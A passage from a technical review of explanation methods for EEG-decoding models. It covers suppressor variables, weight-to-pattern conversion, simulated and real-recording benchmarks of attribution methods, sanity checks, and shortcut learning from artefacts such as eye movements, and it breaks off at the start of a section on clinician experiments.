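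Attribution methods also give the suppressor a score. In a trial with s = 1 and d = 2, the electrodes read 3 and 2, and the decoder's output is 1. With a baseline of zero, adding channel 1 raises the output by 3 and adding channel 2 lowers it by 2, in either order, so the Shapley values are +3 and −2. For this decoder, input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, standard LRP and occlusion with zeros produce the same two numbers.

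The scores also change with the noise. If d is −2 instead, the electrodes read −1 and −2, and the scores are −1 and +2. The brain signal is the same and the output is still 1, but the only evidence for the signal now seems to come from the electrode that doesn't record it.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose converting the weights into a *pattern*, which describes how strongly the decoded signal appears in each channel. For a decoder with one output ŝ, the pattern is

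a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the table of variances and covariances of the inputs. Here channel 1 has a variance of 2, channel 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1:

Σₓw = (2×1 + 1×(−1), 1×1 + 1×(−1)) = (1, 0)

Each entry in the pattern is the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output, divided by the output's variance. Haufe and colleagues proved that this is the only pattern for which the remaining noise is uncorrelated with the output. Here the covariances are 1 and 0 and the output's variance is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in channel 1 only.

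| For the trial with s = 1 and d = 2 | Channel 1 (signal and noise) | Channel 2 (noise only) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, allowing for correlation | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Smallest change that brings the output to 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

The third row uses a version of Shapley values that accounts for the correlation between channels. If s and d follow normal distributions, a reading of 3 in channel 1 alone suggests a signal of 1.5, because half of that channel's variance is noise. Adding channel 2 shows that the noise was unusually high, which lowers the estimate to 1. Channel 2 alone gives no information about the signal, so the estimate from it is 0. Averaging each channel's contribution over the two possible orders gives scores of 1.25 for channel 1 and −0.25 for channel 2. The noise channel's score is much smaller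 than before but still not zero.

The fourth row is a counterfactual explanation. The nearest recording with an output of 0 has a reading of 2.5 in both channels. A higher reading in channel 2 would have changed the result, but a patient who heard this would learn only about the software, not about her brain.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general version of the problem, in which the two channels' noise can have any correlation. Whenever the noise is correlated, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all include the suppressor in their explanations. The pattern gives it zero relevance, as do a few other methods, including one form of Shapley values that divides up the model's fit to the labels instead of its output. These methods all use statistics from the training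 data. Most attribution methods use only the model and the recording being explained, so they can't show whether a weight collects signal or removes noise.

Ignoring small scores doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be the largest. In another of Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues' examples, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04, by chance. The best linear combination reaches 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The same can happen with time points. A decoder that detects the brain's response to a sound may subtract the activity just before the sound, and a researcher could then wrongly conclude that the brain responded before the sound began.

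### From two channels to sixty-four

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues tested the conversion of decoder weights into patterns in a simulation with 64 channels arranged in a square. They put the signal in the upper left and lower left corners and a much stronger distractor in the upper left and upper right, and trained linear decoders on 100 such datasets. The decoders gave large weights to the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Correlations with the true signal map ranged from 0.44 to 0.76 for the weights, depending on how the training constrained them, and from 0.96 to 0.99 for the patterns. When most weights were forced to zero, which researchers often do to make a model easier to read, the weights' correlation was only 0.65.

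In this simulation, calculating each channel's covariance with the labels, without training a decoder, recovered the signal map as well as the pattern did. A pattern mostly describes the data and shows little about how a decoder reaches its output.

The difference between weights and patterns also appeared in a real recording, from a volunteer who rested with closed eyes in a parked car. The researchers extracted five components of the alpha rhythm. A single source inside the brain could explain each pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, but the best single source for the weights reached only 0.27 to 0.56. The weights were largest over the middle of the head, even for components that came from the back.

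Researchers still use the conversion for linear decoders. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies it to a speech decoder that uses implanted electrodes, to find which brain areas contributed. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses it with recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. It keeps only the size of each entry, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled.

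A pattern can also mislead. If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will include channels that record the other. If the decoder is poor, noise left in its output will also appear in the pattern. For example, the decoder f(x) = x₁ uses only channel 1, but its pattern is (1, 0.5), which gives channel 2 a substantial value. Attribution methods correctly give channel 2 a value of zero.

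### Is the noise channel's score a mistake?

There is a good case that the scores +3 and −2 are faithful to the model, and that the mistake is to read them as physiology. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients, requires that an input get a nonzero score if it differs from its baseline and this alone changes the output. Channel 2 meets that condition, because if its electrode falls off and reads zero, the output in the example jumps from 1 to 3. A technician would want to know about that dependence, and the pattern (1, 0) would not show it.

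In the 2024 paper, Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods try to identify the inputs a model uses, but they object that people want explanations for other purposes, such as checking a model against medical knowledge or discovering something about a disease. For those purposes, they argue, a high score should at least imply that the input is statistically related to the target. They also question what "using" an input means. The ideal decoder's output is independent of the noise, so if the patient's heart beats more strongly, both channels change but the output stays the same.

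The two sides are considering different changes. Occlusion changes only channel 2, as happens when an electrode comes loose, whereas a change in the patient's heartbeat affects both channels. The attribution score is therefore useful for finding the effect of a faulty electrode, and the pattern for finding where the signal is. But a heatmap usually comes without an explanation of which of these it shows.

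A high score on a channel near the eyes is the most awkward case for a clinician. The decoder may be predicting the label from eye movements, as happened in one of Kessler and colleagues' experiments, or it may be using that channel to subtract eye movements from the other channels. The heatmap could look the same either way, although the first would be a serious flaw and the second is good engineering. Wilming and colleagues note that explanation methods don't distinguish these cases. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the eye channel predicts the label by itself. That takes many labelled recordings, so a clinician can't do it from one patient's heatmap.

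Models that are interpretable by design have the same problem. The two-channel decoder is about as simple as a model can be, but a reader who can see both of its weights still can't tell what they are for without also knowing the correlation between the channels, which the weights don't show.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Weights and patterns agree when channels are uncorrelated, but EEG channels rarely are. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LRP and several other methods failed to reject suppressors in a simulation. It also acknowledges that the effect of suppressors on explanations in real applications is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields. It recommends running realistic simulations for each field.

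Deletion tests, a common way to measure faithfulness, don't settle the dispute. An analyst removes the inputs with the highest scores and checks how much the model's error increases. In the two-channel example, the average squared error is 0 with both channels, 1 without channel 2 and 2 without channel 1. The test therefore confirms that channel 2 matters to the decoder, but it can't show whether the channel contains real signal.

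### XAI-TRIS: puzzles with known answers

Deep networks can combine inputs in ways that a linear example doesn't cover. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) is a benchmark for such cases, made of 64 by 64 pixel images. Each image contains one or two Tetris-like shapes, a T or an L, on a noisy background. The model has to classify the image by its shapes, so the researchers know which pixels matter.

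In the simplest of the four tasks, either a T is added to the background in one corner or an L is added in the other. The second task multiplies the shape into the background instead. In the third, the shape can be anywhere and in any of four orientations. In the fourth, every image contains both shapes, each with a positive or negative sign, and the class depends on whether the signs match. The background is independent noise in each pixel, smoothed noise, or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so background pixels can act as suppressors.

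Clark and colleagues trained a linear model and two kinds of neural network, each to an average accuracy of at least about 80%, and applied 16 explanation methods. They also included four "explanations" that ignore the model, such as random numbers and an edge detector, which highlights sharp changes in brightness. One measure was the share of the total score that fell on the shapes.

No method was best throughout. Most did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, as the theory of suppressors predicts. On smoothed noise, the edge detector beat nearly all of them on two of the four tasks, the one with moving shapes and the one with matching signs. Networks with similar accuracy could also have very different maps, so the explanations might change substantially if a hospital replaced one model with another of equal accuracy.

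PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the idea of patterns to neural networks, did well on the linear task and best of all on the task with matching signs, where the shapes stay in fixed places, but they did worse when the shapes moved. This is a problem for EEG because a seizure discharge can begin at any moment in a recording. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) presents a newer attempt to extend patterns to non-linear models. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues report that recent extensions improved results on benchmarks with non-linear data and reject suppressors under specified conditions.

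XAI-TRIS arguably counts some faithful maps as wrong. If a network compares a shape with the background to cancel out smooth noise, a faithful map should include the background. The benchmark treats every score on the background as an error, so a low result may mean either that the explanation method failed or that the network was removing noise. Clark and colleagues warn that strict benchmarks like theirs could lead people to reject a useful method. They also advise caution about the moving shapes, which had to stand out strongly for the networks to learn the task.

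The edge detector's success is harder to explain away. It shows that a map can look right without containing any information about the model, though it doesn't prove that the other maps were unfaithful. Similarly, a neurologist who sees a heatmap highlight an obvious spike can't tell from this alone whether the heatmap reflects the model, because a tool that only highlighted sharp waves would have marked the spike too.

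### Twelve methods on simulated EEG

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal ran the kind of field-specific simulation that the 2021 paper had called for. They used SEREEGA, a program that places artificial sources inside a model of the head and calculates what scalp electrodes would record. Each segment lasted one second and had 62 channels. The background was noise from other points in the brain plus independent noise at each electrode.

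They created three tasks and trained a separate convolutional network for each:

- In the timing task, the network had to recognise four kinds of brief deflection. Two were positive, at 60 and 900 milliseconds. The other two were negative, both at 500 milliseconds, but came from different sources.
- In the frequency task, a burst of activity fell into one of four bands between 3 and 58 Hz.
- In the location task, the source was in the left or right half of the brain.

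They repeated each task at five noise levels. The networks had the following accuracy on test data:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Timing (chance 25%) | Frequency (chance 25%) | Location (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 dB (least noise) | 99.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| −12 dB | 95.4% | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| −16 dB | 90.2% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| −19 dB | 84.9% | 57.1% | 82.1% |
| −23 dB (most noise) | 73.7% | 42.0% | 71.7% |

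At the highest noise level, the frequency network misclassified more than half of the segments. If a relevance map doesn't highlight the signal at that level, the explanation method may still be accurate, because the network itself may have missed the signal.

The researchers compared twelve methods that produce heatmaps. For timing and frequency, they measured how much of the total relevance fell within the artificial signal. DeepLIFT came first in both tasks, closely followed by LRP and input times gradient. Grad-CAM and two of its variants, Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM, did worst because their maps are coarse in time.

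DeepLIFT came first, but the top three methods perform nearly the same calculation in a network of rectified linear units, such as this one. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal suggest that DeepLIFT did well because it avoids saturation, where a strong signal leaves the gradient close to zero. But input times gradient has no protection against saturation and came close behind, so avoiding saturation probably wasn't the main reason.

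In the frequency task, the correct answer was the stretch of the recording that contained the burst. A map could therefore score well by showing when the burst happened, even if it didn't show that the network had responded to 10 Hz rather than 20 Hz. The researchers acknowledge that heatmaps of this kind leave the decisive feature uncertain, and suggest following them with tests that alter particular frequency bands.

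### Shuffled labels and reset weights

A map can highlight the signal without reflecting what the network learned, as the edge detector did. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal therefore added two randomisation tests that Adebayo and colleagues had developed for image models. One shuffled the labels, so that the network had no real relationship to learn, and the other replaced the trained network's weights with random ones. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal in both tests, and one that stays the same mostly reflects the recording.

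They used correlation and a measure of visual similarity to compare the maps from before and after. The maps from saliency, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, FullGrad and Grad-CAM++ stayed much the same, although several of these methods had done well at finding the signal. Saliency is particularly risky because it was accurate in the frequency task, yet its maps look convincing even when the network has learned nothing.

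DeepLIFT, LRP, input times gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Saliency failed, although Adebayo and colleagues found that it passed on photographs, as did Grad-CAM. A method that passes on images may therefore still fail on EEG.

Later work has weakened the test itself. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, collect three objections to the version that randomises weights:

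- Researchers often randomise one layer at a time, starting from the output. The early layers then keep working normally and pass on much of the original information, so even a faithful map may change little.
- The usual similarity measures reward noisy maps. Two maps full of random speckle have almost no similarity, so a method that produces speckle appears very sensitive to the model.
- Preparing the maps for comparison can alter the result. Taking absolute values, for example, removes the sign.

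Hedström and colleagues propose two revised tests. The first averages the maps over many slightly altered copies of the input, usually 50, to remove speckle before the comparison. On photographs, this made gradient-based methods look worse and slightly narrowed the gap between the best and worst methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another. The second drops the similarity measure and checks whether the map becomes more disordered once all the weights are random. No method was consistently best across the datasets and networks.

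The objection about noise applies to the EEG study, which used the same kinds of similarity measure. It gives some reason to doubt the good results for input times gradient and related methods, whose maps vary from one time point to the next. It gives little reason to doubt saliency's failure, because a bias in favour of noisy gradients should have helped saliency pass. The results may also partly reflect how each method handles signs. An input-times-gradient map can change by flipping from positive to negative, which a saliency map can't do because it normally has no negative values.

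Even with a perfect similarity measure, passing the test would not show that a channel with a large score carries signal. The Shapley values in the two-channel example depend entirely on the decoder's weights, so replacing the weights 1 and −1 with random ones, such as 0.3 and 0.8, changes the scores from +3 and −2 to +0.9 and +1.6. The scores therefore pass the test, even though the channel without signal has a large score in the trained decoder.

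### Why location gave a different winner

In the location task, Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM matched the correct answer best. DeepLIFT, LRP and input times gradient also did well, but less so. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests and ScoreCAM did not, so Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend Grad-CAM for finding relevant channels when the signal is fairly clear. But at the highest noise level, Grad-CAM's accuracy fell faster than that of other methods.

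A change in the scoring is part of the explanation. Electrical activity from a single source reaches every electrode to some degree, so no channel counts as wrong. The researchers instead scored each map by cosine similarity, which measures how closely its overall shape matches the signal's spread over the scalp. That spread is smooth, and Grad-CAM's coarse maps tend to be smooth too.

The network also suited Grad-CAM because it processed each electrode separately through five layers before combining them. Many EEG networks mix electrodes early, which makes Grad-CAM unsuitable for them.

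A deeper problem is that the correct answer in the location task is a pattern, which shows where the signal appears, while DeepLIFT and similar methods follow what the network does with each channel. A network can identify the hemisphere from a few electrodes and use others to subtract noise, as in the two-channel example. A faithful map of that calculation would not look like the smooth spread of the signal, so DeepLIFT may have scored lower on location partly because it was more faithful. The experiment can't show whether that happened, because nobody knows how the trained network used the channels.

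### Newer networks, and what an artificial EEG leaves out

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal tested one fairly simple network. Shama and colleagues later used the same simulation program with five models, three of them large pretrained ones. They generated 400 five-second segments with 32 channels, in four classes that differed only in frequency band. They then converted the scores from four explanation methods into frequencies and brain locations.

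DeepLIFT did well but no longer led. It identified the right band in 94 to 99.5% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 99.8 to 100% for Deep SHAP. This test fills the gap in the earlier one because it scored methods on whether they identified the band. However, the classes differed only by band, which made the classification trivial for all five models.

Accuracy for location ranged from 60% to 69% across the pairings of model and method, compared with 20% for guessing among the five regions. Integrated gradients had a slight advantage. The average error was about 3 centimetres. It is unclear what these results show about the models, because Shama and colleagues chose the source location at random for each segment, regardless of its class. A model therefore did not need to locate the activity to predict the class. The conversion also multiplies each score by the estimated activity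 at that location, so strong sources tend to stand out whatever the model does. A comparison with the activity estimate alone would show how much the explanation adds, as the edge detector comparison did for images.

Both EEG simulations show that some methods can find a planted signal in a clean, well-defined task, but they don't support a single ranking of methods. Ma and Wang found that the ranking on patients' recordings also changes from model to model. The recommendation to use DeepLIFT or LRP is also hard to apply in full, because Shama and colleagues could not find a working version of LRP for the three large models, which are transformers.

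Artificial EEG leaves out much of what makes real EEG difficult. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal note that their simulated data lacked artefacts and the signal changes that occur as a person learns or the situation shifts. Their background contained no chewing, loose electrodes or medication effects, and their deflections had neat shapes and well-controlled timing. In an intensive care unit, a detector may respond to a combination of a rhythm, its gradual change and the patient's abnormal background activity. An explanation method that can find one planted burst may not be able to identify that combination.

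Planting a signal is also not enough to test faithfulness, because it establishes what was in the recording but not what the model did with it. Kechris and colleagues' network, which had two frequency filters, was simple enough for researchers to know both. For a trained network such as SPaRCNet, nobody has an independent account of the calculation to check a heatmap against.

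## Tests on real EEG recordings

Real EEG recordings have no known correct explanation to compare a heatmap against, so researchers have to use indirect tests, each of which a wrong map can pass. They delete the highest-scoring parts of a recording and see how the model's output changes, compare maps from different methods, retrain the model to see whether its map changes, or check whether the map fits what neurologists know about the brain.

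### What the indirect tests measure

A deletion test ranks the channels, or stretches of time, by their scores. The software masks the top one, then the top two, and so on, and records the model's score F after each step. The average fall over K steps is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = (1/K) × Σₖ [F(0) − F(k)]

Suppose a seizure score starts at 2.0 and falls to 1.4, 0.8 and 0.5 as researchers mask the three top-ranked channels one after another. The falls from the starting score are 0.6, 1.2 and 1.5, and their mean, the AOPC, is 1.1. If masking three random channels gives an AOPC of only 0.2, the top-ranked channels affect the model's output more than random ones do. Researchers also mask each channel on its own and check whether the channels with the highest scores cause the largest falls. They report the result as a rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the two orders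 match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

A masked recording isn't normal EEG, so the output may fall because the input is strange, as with a flat-line baseline, rather than because evidence is missing. Deletion can also make an important channel look useless if its neighbours carry the same rhythm. Retraining the model without the suspect channels avoids strange inputs, but it produces a different model, which may rely on other features of the signal.

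Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence if the methods perform similar calculations, as several do. Stability across retrained models can't rule out an artefact, because every version can learn to use one that runs through the whole dataset. An explanation that fits known physiology is plausible but may not be faithful to the model.

### Foundation models: better results for channels than for time

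Ma and Wang ran the broadest of the 2026 tests. They applied six explanation methods to five foundation models, which developers pretrain on large collections of EEG, mostly without labels, and then adapt to a task. One task was to separate normal from abnormal recordings in a hospital collection of 2,993 sessions. For two of the methods, the correlation between a channel's score and the effect of masking it was as follows:

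| Model | Integrated gradients, normal | Integrated gradients, abnormal | Occlusion, normal | Occlusion, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.712 | 0.979 | 0.594 | 0.991 |
| EEGMamba | 0.591 | 0.712 | 0.991 | 0.900 |
| LaBraM | −0.146 | 0.551 | 0.720 | 0.627 |
| EEGPT | 0.058 | 0.490 | 0.717 | 0.670 |
| BIOT | −0.350 | 0.094 | −0.412 | 0.762 |

CBraMod's results for abnormal recordings look excellent. Five of the six methods scored at least 0.956, and four of them picked the same five channels, mostly over the temporal lobes, where abnormal discharges are common. With BIOT, integrated gradients was nearly useless on abnormal recordings, and on normal ones its ranking was, if anything, reversed.

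Occlusion scored −0.412 on BIOT's normal recordings, which is surprising because both occlusion and the test work by masking. Ma and Wang add up occlusion's scores over short stretches of each channel, whereas the test masks the whole channel. The two kinds of masking apparently affect BIOT quite differently.

Ma and Wang recommend choosing the best scorer for each model and task. But the scorer that does best out of six will usually look better than it is, so it needs a second test on new recordings. The caption to these results also lists only one subject for each class, so the numbers may describe just two people, although the paper calls its analyses population-level.

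To test the time dimension, Ma and Wang used recordings of generalised periodic discharges, which are sharp waves that repeat across the whole head. They divided each recording into 5, 9 or 15 segments, depending on the model. With CBraMod, four methods reached 0.8, but occlusion scored −0.7 and Grad-CAM −0.9. With LaBraM, no method gave a statistically significant result.

Five stretches are too few for a firm result. Eight of the 120 ways to order five items give a ρ of at least 0.8, so a random ranking would reach that score about 7% of the time. SHAP scored a perfect 1.0 on EEGMamba, which Ma and Wang report as significant at p < 0.001. But a random ranking would match perfectly once in 120 tries, or about 0.8% of the time, and they made 18 such comparisons, which makes at least one chance match more likely.

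Periodic discharges may also be an unusually hard test. The same wave repeats every second or so, so masking one stretch leaves the others in place. The researchers also averaged the scores by position in the recording, but the discharges may occur at different positions in different recordings.

Averaging across trials also hides much about which channels mattered in each one. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) used a version of LRP adapted to transformers to explain how LaBraM classified real or imagined movements of the left or right fist. They masked the top ten channels one after another in 596 trials. With a separate ranking for each trial, the AOPC was 0.804 for LRP, 0.340 for input times gradient and 0.052 for a random order. With one average ranking for all trials, it fell to 0.393 for LRP and 0.096 for input times gradient. Papers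 usually print the average map, which can be a poor guide to a particular decision.

Retraining LaBraM sometimes reversed the signs of these average maps, so the same electrodes stood out but with the colours swapped. The researchers therefore ignored the signs and compared only the sizes of the scores. This works for finding important electrodes, but a doctor could no longer tell evidence for the output from evidence against it.

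### Seizures and doctors' notes

Shama and colleagues had something closer to a correct answer to check against, because clinical notes recorded where each patient's seizures began. They used recordings from 124 patients in another collection at the same hospital to train five models to recognise seizures in two-second windows, with an accuracy of 86 to 88%. The models received no information about where the seizures started. The researchers combined the integrated-gradients scores from the first 30 seconds of each seizure into a score for each of five brain regions, and took the highest-scoring region as the predicted origin.

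The prediction's accuracy was about 50%, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. A stricter comparison is the 36% accuracy of always naming the right posterior region, where seizures began in 45 of the 124 patients. It is also unclear how much the models contributed, because seizure activity is often strongest near its origin and, as in the simulation, the conversion favours strong sources.

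The frequency results matched the notes better. Delta and theta, the slowest bands, had the highest scores, and notes mentioned theta abnormalities for 43% of patients and delta for 35%, but alpha for only 12% and beta for 11%. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because EEG is normally strongest at low frequencies and the conversion favours strong activity here as well. Shama and colleagues had also filtered out everything above 30 Hz, so gamma activity could receive almost no score. Repeating the analysis with models trained on shuffled labels, as in the randomisation tests on simulated EEG, would show how much of the match comes from the recordings alone.

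### Five explanations of one depression model

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* examines a single network in more detail. The network learned to distinguish 70 people with moderate to severe depression from 70 healthy volunteers, and correctly classified 91% of people when tested on those it had not trained on. Šarčević and Frid ranked the 19 channels with five methods and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of channels two methods put in the same order.

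Integrated gradients and permutation had a τ of 0.89, so they agreed on about 94% of pairs. This agreement is informative because permutation uses no gradients. It swaps a channel's signal between recordings and measures the effect on the output. The highest value, 0.93, was between integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, but it is probably less informative. Grad-CAM couldn't separate the channels properly in this network, so the researchers supplemented it with input times gradient, a close relative of integrated gradients.

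Deep SHAP agreed only weakly with the other methods. Its τ values of 0.36 to 0.44 correspond to agreement on about 70% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This is surprising because Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which usually gives results close to those of integrated gradients. Part of the reason may be that Deep SHAP compared each recording with 40 real ones instead of a flat line or noise, but changing the baseline for integrated gradients made little difference. The study had no deletion test, so it is unclear whether Deep SHAP or the other methods came closer to what the network computed.

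The researchers trained five versions of the network on different subsets of people. Across these versions, the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was between 0.55 and 0.58 for every method. The methods were therefore about equally stable, but none was very stable. Maps over time varied so much between versions and people that Šarčević and Frid left them out of the main analysis. Together with Ma and Wang's results, this suggests that a neurologist may not be able to rely on a heatmap to find which seconds of a long recording to look at.

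### Earlier tests on brain-computer interfaces

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, applied seven interpretation methods to two small networks. The EEG recordings came from people who imagined movements, saw a computer misread their choices, or grew drowsy in a driving simulator. The researchers set short stretches of a channel to zero and checked whether the scores a method gave those stretches predicted the change in the network's output. Median correlations ranged from 0.4 to 1 for input times gradient, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP. For saliency, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, they were mostly near zero, no better than for a map of random numbers.

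The test somewhat favours the four methods that scored best, because in a linear model their scores equal the effect of setting each voltage to zero, whereas saliency ignores the voltage. Cui and colleagues suggest this partly explains why saliency scored lower. But saliency also failed the randomisation tests on simulated EEG, so there is little reason to choose it for a clinical display.

Even the better methods failed on some recordings. In one example, the two networks had similar-looking maps. For one network, deleting the highlighted 7% of the data cut the probability of its chosen class from 0.5 to 0. For the other, deleting the top channel raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.98. A reader couldn't have seen this difference in the maps, so Cui and colleagues recommend printing the deletion results next to each map. This takes some extra runs of the model and would let a doctor discard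 the worst maps.

Two studies from 2024 looked at which channels a model needs. Rajpura and Meena (2024), in *Towards Optimising EEG Decoding using Post-hoc Explanations and Domain Knowledge*, used a public dataset of 109 people who moved, or imagined moving, the left or right fist. They trained a separate model for each person and kept the 16 people whose models beat chance by at least ten percentage points.

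| Channels used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 64 | 72.6% |
| 21 near the brain's movement areas | 70.9% |
| 17 that Grad-CAM ranked highest in the 64-channel models | 66.6% |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, yet Grad-CAM highlighted very different channels in the two sets of models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either set. The last row was significantly worse than the first, so the channels Grad-CAM highlighted were less useful than channels picked from a textbook. Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong channels, or those channels may have been useful mainly in combination with others, for example to cancel noise.

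Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena (2024), in *Quantifying Spatial Domain Explanations in BCI using Earth Mover's Distance*, measured how well models fit physiology by calculating the least total movement needed to shift each model's 21 most important channels onto the 21 channels near the brain's movement areas. A classifier based on the covariances between channels had the smallest distance, 7.2, and the highest accuracy, 73.6%. A transformer had a distance of 8.9 and an accuracy of 68.6%, and EEGNet had a distance of 9.3 and an accuracy of 67.0%.

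This is weak evidence that models with more plausible maps are more accurate. There were only three models, and the researchers acknowledge that they selected participants by the first model's accuracy. They also used a different method to find that model's important channels, so the distances may partly reflect the explanation methods.

### Looking for shortcuts

Rajpura and colleagues suspected that some of the unexpected channels reflected artefacts. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues, who used the same public dataset, identified eye movements as a likely source, because the screen showed a target on the left or right and people may have looked towards it. The researchers trained LaBraM five times on this task. Three of the trained models performed close to chance on new people, and their LRP scores were concentrated at the electrodes nearest the eyes. The other two exceeded 70% accuracy and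 had their highest scores towards the sides of the head.

The electrodes highlighted in that second map were too far out to the side, closer to brain regions linked with eye movements than to the hand area, even though the map looks right for a task about left and right hands. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues therefore removed ten suspect electrodes and retrained the model 20 times. The median balanced accuracy fell from 0.736 to 0.530, barely better than guessing. Training on those ten electrodes alone gave an average of 0.635, not far below the 0.664 for all 64.

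This is much better evidence than the heatmap alone, because the retrained models were never given a masked recording. It shows that the models depended heavily on those electrodes, but not which signal they used, and jaw muscles lie under some of the same electrodes. Eye movements may not explain the 2024 results, because those researchers had removed everything below 8 Hz, where most of the electrical signal from eye movements lies.

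Cui and colleagues found several artefacts by inspecting individual maps. A network used muscle tension to classify a driver as alert, and a noisy electrode to make another decision. In the experiment with computer errors, a network used blinks to classify the computer's choice as correct, perhaps because people blinked in relief.

Whether such a signal counts as a shortcut depends on what the decoder is for. Blinks are good evidence for a drowsiness alarm, and removing them from one driver's recordings reduced accuracy by about 30 percentage points. A communication system that relied on blinks and muscle tension would be useless to someone who can't control either.

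Heatmaps are less likely to reveal the effects of medication or age, which can change the whole recording. In the depression study, the healthy volunteers took no psychiatric medication, but the paper doesn't report what the patients took. The men with depression were nine years older on average than the men without it. Benzodiazepines, a common group of sedatives, increase beta activity, and the alpha rhythm tends to slow with age. The network could have learned to detect either difference, and high scores for beta activity would look much the same whether depression or a sedative had caused that activity. Comparing medicated with unmedicated patients would test for the effects of medication more directly.

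The recording site poses a similar problem. Ma and Wang list hospitals, recording devices and uneven electrode contact as possible shortcuts for foundation models, but they didn't test for each one separately. A hospital's equipment may leave a faint trace in every channel, in which case no part of the map would look suspicious. Testing the model at a hospital that supplied no training data is a better check than the map.

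Research on images has met the same difficulty. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) points out that most heatmap checks assume a person can see the shortcut. Neural networks can identify a person's sex from a brain scan, for example, but clinicians generally can't find the features that reveal it. The paper compares maps statistically over a whole dataset instead of inspecting them one at a time.

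### When a plausible map is evidence

A plausible map should raise confidence when a reader could have predicted it in detail and a faulty model would probably have produced a different one. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues ran a test of this kind by training LaBraM to detect heartbeats in EEG. The heart's electrical field is strongest at the electrodes nearest to it. In every version of the model, the scores were concentrated at Iz, low on the back of the head, which was the electrode closest to the heart in that dataset.

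Their work on emotion is less conclusive but uses a good control. People in virtual reality moved a thumb to report how excited they felt, and the map for excitement highlighted electrodes over the brain's movement areas, so the model could have detected the thumb movement instead of excitement. But people also used the thumb to report how pleasant the experience was, and the map for pleasantness didn't have this pattern. That counts against the thumb explanation, although the models were only about 55% accurate.

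Šarčević and Frid note that researchers have not agreed on any EEG marker for depression, so there is no similarly sharp prediction to test. The top channels in their combined ranking were at the right side, back and front of the head. Ma and Wang, using other recordings and models, found that frontal and central channels on both sides supported a diagnosis of depression. Both papers describe their maps as broadly consistent with earlier research, but that research has reported so many different abnormalities that such consistency is easy to achieve.

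Ma and Wang also looked for an imbalance in alpha activity between the left and right frontal areas, a much-studied possible sign of depression. The maps didn't show one, and Ma and Wang suggested that the model probably used the imbalance implicitly. They attributed widespread gamma scores in healthy people partly to muscles and small eye movements. Either explanation may be true. But a match with physiology is very weak evidence for the model if any mismatch can be explained too, because then no result would count against it.

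Shama and colleagues' results for autism have the same weakness. LaBraM distinguished autistic from non-autistic participants with 66% accuracy, and the researchers mapped only the correct decisions. Delta activity mattered most for the autistic group and alpha activity for the non-autistic group. The researchers call this consistent with prior work, but their introduction describes EEG findings in autism as mixed and mentions gamma activity as a possible difference.

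Širca, Alimardani and Zafeiriou (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined six foundation models on ten datasets and found that relevance fell broadly on brain regions suited to the task. This is mildly reassuring, since a model that relied entirely on loose electrodes would probably produce a different map. But the best fist-movement models also had maps that were broadly right, with high scores on the sides of the head. Serious doubts about them emerged only after a closer look and 40 rounds of retraining, half of them without the suspect electrodes.

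These studies also show little about explanations of wrong outputs, the ones a doctor most needs to question. Ma and Wang analysed only correct outputs with a probability of at least 0.7, and Shama and colleagues mapped only correct decisions in their patient data. But Cui and colleagues included errors. The network had misclassified the recording in which deleting the top channel raised the probability to 0.98.

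## Experiments with clinicians reading EEG

A faithful explanation may still not help the doctor who reads it. Few researchers have tested this directly by having clinicians read EEG with and without the explanation and comparing their answers with an agreed label. The best-known experiment used a prototype model, which classifies a recording by comparing it with stored recordings from other patients.

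### How a prototype model decides

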